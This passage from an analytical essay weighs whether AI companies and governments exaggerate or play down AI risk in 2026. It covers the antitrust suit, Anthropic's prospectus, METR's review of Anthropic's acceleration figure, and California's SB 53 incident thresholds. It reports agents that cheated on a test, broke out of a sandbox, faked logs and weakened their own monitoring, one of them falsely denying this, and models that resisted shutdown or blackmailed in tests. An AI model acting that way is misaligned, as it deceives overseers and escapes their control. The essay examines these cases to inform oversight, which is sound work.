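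Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks answered "go ahead". He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace themselves and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He said they already had good business reasons to do so, since customers want predictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous claims for damages. He would support them if they slowed down, but if they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick.

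A sincere company could fail this test. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position in those terms. A company in this situation would ask for a binding agreement and keep racing until it got one.

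Sacks could reply that these payoffs are wrong for companies with a large lead. If the rest of the industry were so far behind that a company slowing down alone still got 2.5, that company would do better to slow down than to race a rival that refused to slow down. His argument is therefore stronger when the companies' lead is larger. Amodei has said that pacing would not sacrifice the leading developers' commercial advantage, but he was describing a coordinated slowdown.

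The companies' record since then is mixed. By November outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. OpenAI had already paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and some of its largest runs for longer. But METR found in October that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" and that pacing did not mean halting training, so outsiders have no clear way to tell whether Anthropic has slowed down at all. If Anthropic published a target for the pace, they would have much better evidence than an essay provides.

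### The antitrust suit

Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way. Five days later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

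The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the July statement as an early sign of the alleged agreement. The statement's signatories complained of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to do something, and several executives praising the same essay may not be enough.

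Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law covering certain safety conversations. The lawsuit, even if weak, suggests that the legal risk was real, which makes it less likely that the companies' worry was a pretence. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. But Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, so the law does not excuse a company that does nothing.

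The suit also conflicts with the charge that the companies' warnings are marketing, because subscribers would have lost nothing if the calls for a slowdown were only talk. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

So far the warnings have not led to the rules that regulatory capture would require. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so a start-up can ignore it without breaking the law.

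### Do alarming findings sell models?

The timing of some warnings looks suspicious. Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model, five days after publishing its June call for the option to slow down. In May 2025, it launched Claude 4 together with a safety report describing a test in which the model attempted blackmail.

But coincidences like these are easy to find. If a company releases a major model every 60 days and publishes alarming research at random times, about a quarter of that research will appear within a week of a launch. Safety reports are also bound to appear alongside models, because developers test a model before releasing it and publish the results at launch. To show that a company times its findings for effect, a critic would have to list all of them and show that the alarming ones appear near launches more often than the others.

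A company's choice of which findings to publish may be more informative. A month after the Claude 4 report, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", which found similar behaviour in other companies' models too, making it poor advertising for Claude. Google DeepMind's team published an experiment that made its own model's shutdown resistance look less sinister. Much of the other evidence on shutdown comes from universities and Palisade Research, which have no models to sell, although a research group can still benefit from attention.

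The critics also disagree about whether fear is good for business. LeCun calls the doom warnings bad marketing. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei was feeding the public's hostility to AI, which has helped turn communities against data centres. Amodei blamed a "crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

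A warning about AI could frighten the public and still impress investors. Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI as a "positioning statement" as well as a warning. Anthropic's valuation offers a rough check on whether investors reward such warnings. It rose about 5.3-fold, from $183 billion in 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. The company's annual revenue rate rose about 5.2-fold, from roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Revenue growth is therefore enough to explain the rise in valuation, and there is no sign that investors paid a growing premium for the sense of danger. They might have paid a constant premium throughout, which this comparison could not detect.

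### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic repeated its warnings in the filing for its planned share sale, the document where exaggeration is most likely to have legal consequences. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation. The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

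A company selling shares in the United States must disclose the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. This makes a prospectus more trustworthy than a podcast. But the law mostly punishes companies for leaving risks out. Listing a remote danger does a company little harm and may help it in court later, which is why long lists are normal, as the share-sale expert Jay Ritter told CBS News. A statement that AI "could" threaten humanity would also be hard to prove false, because it is compatible with almost any probability.

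Legal caution explains only part of the filing. SpaceX, which also develops frontier AI and files under the same law, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors, or about 15% compared with Anthropic's 28%. Anthropic's founders also presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This makes the warning part of the sales pitch, since the more dangerous AI is, the more reason there is to invest in a company that promises to build it carefully. Models have resisted shutdown and used blackmail in tests, so the passages on both are accurate as far as they go, but an investor could easily miss that the blackmail took place in a fictional company.

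### Flattery and distraction

An essay in Prospect criticises the reaction to Coxon and Hubinger for a different reason. It argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of exceptional men who create things too powerful for anyone else to understand. On this view, those who praise AI and those who fear it both advertise its power. The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that critics from outside the industry are put in the "sceptics box" while journalists listen in awe to insiders.

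This is a fair description of much of the news coverage, and it is a good reason to consult people with other expertise, particularly on questions such as how institutions respond to a threat, where AI engineers have no special knowledge. But it doesn't show that the insiders are wrong, because the same complaint would apply if the danger were real.

The essay also quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who argues that building regulations around "a future fantasy" means losing sight of where power really lies. The present harms the essay lists include floods of low-quality AI text, the use of creators' work without permission, the energy that data centres consume, the poor treatment of data workers, and job losses.

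If the distraction charge is right, the companies' warnings should leave out harms that would be expensive for them to fix. There is some evidence that they do. In his September essay, Amodei named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and Anthropic has published a framework for dealing with job losses that it says it is prepared to fund. But he left out copyright and the treatment of data workers, which would cost AI companies money immediately to address. The White House accord has a similar gap, with controls that cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking.

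That doesn't yet show that one concern displaced the other. An essay about the pace of development wouldn't necessarily discuss copyright, and there might have been no accord on present harms even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Better evidence would come from tracking particular bills on copyright or working conditions to see whether legislators dropped them to deal with catastrophic risk. The two concerns also overlap. Evaluators who can see inside a company could report ordinary security failures as well as signs of an AI takeover, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was itself a present harm.

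### Do the companies believe their own warnings?

Most leaders of the largest technology companies have played down the danger of AI, which suggests that warning of extinction is not a good way to sell it. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, called the labs' fears a "distraction" in September 2026, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

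This is strong evidence against an industry-wide strategy. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, which were small newcomers competing with much larger companies and had more need for a story that set them apart.

The warnings are also older than the companies. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei researched AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Altman and Amodei did not invent the idea to sell their products. A cynic could answer that Altman's concern helped OpenAI attract money and talented staff at the start, so an early date proves less in his case than in Bostrom's.

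Warnings are harder to dismiss as attempts to raise a company's value when they come from people who gave something up by leaving it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. He has since called Hubinger's figure of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he left. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left about a week earlier and accused AI companies of underinvesting in safety.

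Liron Shapira, who campaigns on AI risk, agrees that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried, and thinks this makes the company hypocritical, because its work makes building AI seem acceptable for anyone. Sacks told CBS News in September that it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity. He said Amodei should explain how to make it safe or "step aside", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Amodei answers that others would build it anyway and that the size of the risk depends on how they do it. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

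### An interested speaker can be right

A motive to exaggerate makes a company's warning weaker evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. Suppose a company would warn of extinction 80% of the time if the risk were serious and, because warnings are good for business, 60% of the time if it were not. The warning should then multiply the odds of a serious risk by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, which would move someone who began at 10% to about 13%. If the company were equally likely to warn in either case, that person should stay at 10% and look for other evidence.

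Sincere people can also share a mistaken belief. Many researchers joined AI companies because they already believed that AI would transform the world, for good or ill, so the signatures of 1,300 such people are much weaker evidence than 1,300 independent judgements. Working closely with the newest models gives them information that others lack, but it doesn't correct for the beliefs they arrived with.

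Amodei exaggerated in his account of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that the agents attacked targets "unrelated to the task at hand", but by OpenAI's account they were looking for the answers to their test. He also called them a "fanatically devoted collective", although a habit of cheating that training had rewarded would explain most of what they did. In the same passage, he acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

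Amodei's forecast is more important and will soon be possible to check. He worried that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, or between March and September 2027, a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Evaluators can test this without waiting for an attack by putting agents into large simulated networks and seeing whether the agents keep control while defenders try to remove them. If the best models of late 2027 still cannot do that, Amodei will have overstated this danger, even if he was sincere.

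## Do AI companies play the danger down?

The opposite accusation is that companies know about dangers they don't admit. Outsiders can rarely test this, because they would have to compare what a company published with what it knew at the time. In November 2026 METR made that comparison for one Anthropic report and found that Anthropic had understated how much its progress was speeding up.

### What companies publish and who checks it

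AI companies publish three main kinds of document about risk. A safety framework sets out what a company will do if its models become dangerous. A system card comes out with a new model and describes how the company tested it. A risk report covers several months and explains how likely the company thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe, and why.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a safety framework that includes rules for risk reports, covering redactions and the choice of outside reviewers. Earlier versions set capability levels and the protections each one required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not keep the risk acceptable, a unilateral commitment the company abandoned in February 2026. The reports matter more without an automatic pause, because they are one of the few ways outsiders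 can learn that there may be a reason to stop.

In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses whether its models might sabotage the company's work. It begins with general reasons for or against expecting this, such as experience with earlier models and what training rewards. It then presents the results of its tests on the models and ends with a rating such as "very low" or "low".

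METR has reviewed several of these arguments and not always accepted them. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not clearly reveal. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen an unredacted version found the evidence "generally clearly represented".

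METR was more critical of what Anthropic wrote in February about automating research. It found the conclusion poorly supported and pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it alone. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to account for the changes.

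These reviews depend on the companies' cooperation. METR needs access to models and internal data, and President Trump's administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the risks from agents inside AI companies.

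### A factor of 1.97

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report said that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code Anthropic put into production. It also said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled its speed.

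The number two matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at that rate of AI-accelerated progress. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which means two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to have made its models much harder to steal by the time it reached the threshold, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

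Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide for security specialists, the company's models now scored so highly on its best task-based tests that it no longer learned much from the results.

METR started work at Anthropic two days before the company published its August report, and continued until 29 October. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. It also read a private version of the report, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic had written that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's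 private numbers.

Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading. If 1.97 was as uncertain as METR's later estimate, there was nearly an even chance that the real figure was above 2. "About a factor of 2, and possibly more" would have described the evidence better.

Anthropic has a partial defence, because "twice as fast as before" and "twice as fast as without AI" are different measures. Suppose that progress was running at 1.97 times the old pace and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase, which is METR's rough estimate for October. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.19 times the old one, so AI was making research 1.97/1.19, or about 1.65, times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic may well have been right that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. But the threshold compares the current pace with the pace before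 AI assistance, and on that measure the company had almost exactly reached the threshold.

Another possible defence comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the public scores are consistent with a speed-up of only about 1.4 times, because one unusually large training run may have produced a single jump. If Ord is right, progress was well short of doubling and Anthropic's conclusion was correct. Readers would still have needed to know that the company's own data gave a figure so close to the threshold.

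The August report understated the trend more than the present danger. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but readers of the report could not see how little time might be left before that rating needed to change. In the spring, METR had criticised Anthropic for neglecting the same thing, a large speed-up that falls short of full automation.

Public documents can also understate progress without misleading wording, because they lag behind the company's internal work. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. Three such models finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic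 details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, six months bring as much progress as more than eleven months used to, so each report goes out of date sooner.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything in it, but METR kept the right to tell readers how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. In a few cases, it had considered information too sensitive to show METR.

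Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He cited commercial sensitivity as well as the danger of helping other developers go faster. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, ETV Bharat reports.

The danger of helping competitors is a good reason to hide what caused the speed-up, but not to hide its size, since a competitor who reads "1.97" learns nothing about how to achieve it. The figure is now public, and Anthropic could have published it in August. However, McCandlish was defending the redactions in METR's report, not the August wording.

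The redactions probably made the danger look smaller, because METR said that the hidden evidence led it to take the doubling more seriously. Readers have to trust METR on that. They had less need to in the spring, when METR could state that none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should read the full November report and supports a proposal to obtain it by subpoena. A subpoena would let someone other than METR check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

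### Anthropic declares its threshold met

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had crossed its own threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. The same amendment set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

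METR's Ajeya Cotra had read the evidence differently. After comparing METR's report with Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The policy applies whether Anthropic observes the doubling or only expects it, so the disagreement should not affect what the company has to do next. It does affect how the August report looks, because Anthropic's earlier judgement was right at the time if the company only expects to double its pace, but may have been wrong if the pace had already doubled. Anthropic had an interest in concluding that the doubling was still to come, but the measurements are uncertain enough for someone to conclude that honestly.

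Elsewhere in the updated prospectus, Anthropic came close to conceding the point. It acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise a future one in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It also wrote that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

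When Anthropic made the declaration, it did not say what it would do differently, only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had already promised a report on the company's pace of progress and new safety and security measures. Without them, the threshold would have had little practical effect.

### One warning, several audiences

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays the danger down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. Other readers found the document alarming. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* called it one of the wildest prospectuses of the decade.

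Both reactions make sense, because Anthropic described a terrible outcome without making clear how likely it was. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, puts the chance of that outcome at more than 10% within a decade, but an investor would not learn this from Anthropic's description.

There is a similar contrast on recursive self-improvement. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making it the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its competitors without it. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic believes that it can keep people in charge of the process. But someone who read only the essay would think that the company might hold back, which the prospectus suggests it can't do.

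Coxon goes further, claiming that executives sound calmer in public than in private. Samuel Marks's remark that employees in more senior roles are more worried lends this some support. The anonymous signatures on the July "Pacing the Frontier" statement may also support it, although those signatories may just have wanted privacy.

There is no record of an executive expressing serious fear in private and dismissing it in public. Amodei is a poor example, since he has warned about the danger in public at length. The claim would matter more for executives who have publicly played down the danger, but Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and could not have observed most of them. Internal messages could settle the question. The antitrust suit over the calls for a slowdown might reveal some if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents.

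### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

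The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be largely true. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still share something the company has not cleared, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, whether METR had permission to see it, and how OpenAI has treated other employees who broke the same rules.

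The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. If they think a badly worded message to an evaluator could get them fired, they will tell evaluators less. Reviews would then find fewer problems even if nothing at the company had improved. The dismissals did not stop all outside criticism. On 22 October METR reported gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its internal agents, and OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

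### Slow to tell the people affected

The time between a company finding an incident and disclosing it is better evidence of concealment than the total delay, because a company can't hide an incident it hasn't noticed. That time varied a lot in 2026. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach one day after discovering it. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had weakened its own monitoring, it took 14 days to disclose this. Anthropic disclosed the false police tip 11 days after finding it.

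The Medicare breach took 44 days to become public, and OpenAI spent the first 30 of them checking the facts before it notified the agency concerned. Checking is reasonable before a public announcement, but it is a weak excuse for not warning the agency. OpenAI could have said only that something might have happened, and the agency could have started its own checks. The delay left the agency uninformed for a month, just as concealment would have, but it looks more like poor procedure than a plan to hide the breach, since OpenAI did eventually report it.

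### The leaked Anthropic bill

Lobbying is another way to test what a company says, because the bills it promotes show which rules it would accept. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

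Under the draft bill, people who evaluated AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws.

The court test would be very hard to meet. Anthropic rated the risks from its own models "low" in August, and METR agreed about the part it reviewed, so a government relying on those assessments could not have shown that a catastrophe was imminent. The more serious worry is about models that do not exist yet. The companies hold much of the evidence about how soon such models might arrive, as the redactions to METR's report show. Under California's shutdown proposal, by contrast, any court challenge would come after the order.

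The lack of licensing matters most if companies can choose their own evaluators. A company could then pick a lenient one, and nothing would guarantee that the evaluator was competent. But a government that controlled licences could shut out evaluators it disliked.

Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that part. This answers one complaint but not those about the court test or licensing. A company that wants some federal law soon might propose a modest one because it is more likely to pass, so a weak draft doesn't prove that the company's public warnings are insincere.

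Still, the draft was hard to reconcile with the urgency of Amodei's September essay. The laws he proposed in November, after the leak, were much stricter. If Anthropic's lobbyists now ask Congress to pass those laws, the company's lobbying will match its words much better.

### Distant risks and present failures

A company could exaggerate distant dangers while playing down present ones. Forecasting superintelligence carries little risk for the company, whereas admitting that a safeguard has failed can lead to lawsuits and lost customers.

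Anthropic's August risk report contained an admission of that kind. For eleven months up to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had not noticed, so anything it said about the filters during that time was too reassuring, though not dishonest. Most news coverage of the report led with the new rating for misalignment instead.

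Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, and both it and OpenAI disclosed many of the year's incidents themselves. The blogger Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* with revealing alarming things it did not have to reveal. He calls the August report moderately good news, provided that the company is not leaving out the worst. Companies that wanted only to look safe would have published much less.

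Anthropic described the acceleration figure, 1.97, as less than 2. A company trying to frighten people would have rounded it up to 2, since faster AI research is the main reason to expect dangerous systems soon. This doesn't fit the idea that companies exaggerate future dangers to distract from present problems. Yet a month later, Amodei overstated some features of the Hugging Face breach in his essay.

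The consequences of each statement may explain both better than a consistent wish to exaggerate or to reassure. An alarming essay does not automatically commit the company to act, but a figure of 2 in a risk report would have triggered its own safety requirements. If this explanation is right, companies should use their most cautious language wherever a statement would oblige them to act. Two examples from one company are not enough to establish that. Researchers could check it by finding claims that appear in both executives' essays and formal reports, and comparing how strongly the companies put them.

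METR's November assessment compared public statements with private data only at Anthropic, which looks worse than its competitors partly because it let an outsider make the comparison. The same comparison would be just as useful at other companies, such as Google DeepMind, which has reported no significant acceleration.

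## Do governments overstate or understate the danger?

Officials disagree about the danger from AI even when they work for the same government. President Donald Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but in June 2026 his Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Official statements are easier to judge alongside the laws and orders that officials produce.

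### Washington's words and actions

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His former adviser David Sacks suspects that the companies want rules because the rules would help them, which contradicts Trump's view if both men mean the same rules.

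Trump also claimed credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. This isn't quite a contradiction, because a government can worry that a model is useful to hackers without expecting it to take over the world. His administration has mostly acted on that narrower worry. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reports that he cancelled President Biden's order on AI safety and introduced his own rules only in June 2026. In December 2025 he signed an order discouraging states from regulating AI. After the Hugging Face breach, however, the White House did more than the word "hoax" would suggest. It persuaded companies to sign a voluntary accord covering unintended hacking, and told them to notify anyone affected by such incidents.

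Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had rejected Jacob Coxon's extinction warning a few days earlier. He said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and that one well-written post had combined people's fears of data centres and change. That may explain why the post spread so far, but people who fear change can still be right about a particular danger. Michael also thought that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms Coxon described, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

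The Pentagon has its own interest in this argument, because it wants to use AI for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way". It declared Anthropic a supply-chain threat after the company insisted on extra safeguards for military use. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, calls AI a race that the United States cannot lose. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, says a runaway agent could break into and damage systems at the Pentagon as well as anywhere else, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. Outside checks on military AI are weak. Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely. California's law on advanced AI exempts lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

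In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. He called Amodei's plan a start but said anyone racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes", according to The National's *Trump blasts AI critics but may meet tech leaders* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, saw a possible role for Congress but warned that lawmakers sometimes respond with too many rules.

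The November 2026 elections strengthened supporters of AI rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI seemed to have decided few votes. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

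The new Democratic majority's power to demand evidence may matter sooner. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects them to do so.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's legislators had to decide how much harm makes a catastrophe. Their law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

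- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

News reports often shorten the first of these to 50 deaths, but 51 serious injuries with no deaths would also count. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 deaths.

The model must also have done one of three things. It could have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could have acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could have evaded the control of its developer or user. Shutdown resistance could fall under evading control, but only if it created a risk of harm on that scale.

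In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that no person was overseeing, and they evaded their developer's control. This behaviour fits two of the definition's three descriptions, but the harm was far below either threshold.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

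| Kind of incident | What else must be true | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury results | No, nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm results from it | No, the harm was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | No, nobody was hurt |
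| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception. Snow's conclusion is still defensible, because to treat that deception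 as reportable, officials would have had to find that it showed a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

The two October cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring are closer to the fourth category. They happened during ordinary engineering work, so the exclusion for tests does not apply, and one agent wrongly denied that the monitor was gone. Whether the cases raised the risk of catastrophe is debatable. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported them, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests.

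A high bar for reporting spares officials from sorting through minor failures, but it also keeps them from learning about near misses. If one escape in 1,000 ended in catastrophe, a state that heard only about catastrophes would miss 999 warnings, on average, before its first report. The agency defends the bar, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but much less so when a company's own models break into another company.

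In his September order, Newsom asked officials how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list, and he revived the kill switch he had once vetoed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent checks on companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to monitor models in training or testing for serious incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's description of these incidents, which covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description would fit the Hugging Face breach but not the October cases, where the agents interfered only with OpenAI's own monitoring. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of companies'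 internal controls.

### Loss of control in the European code

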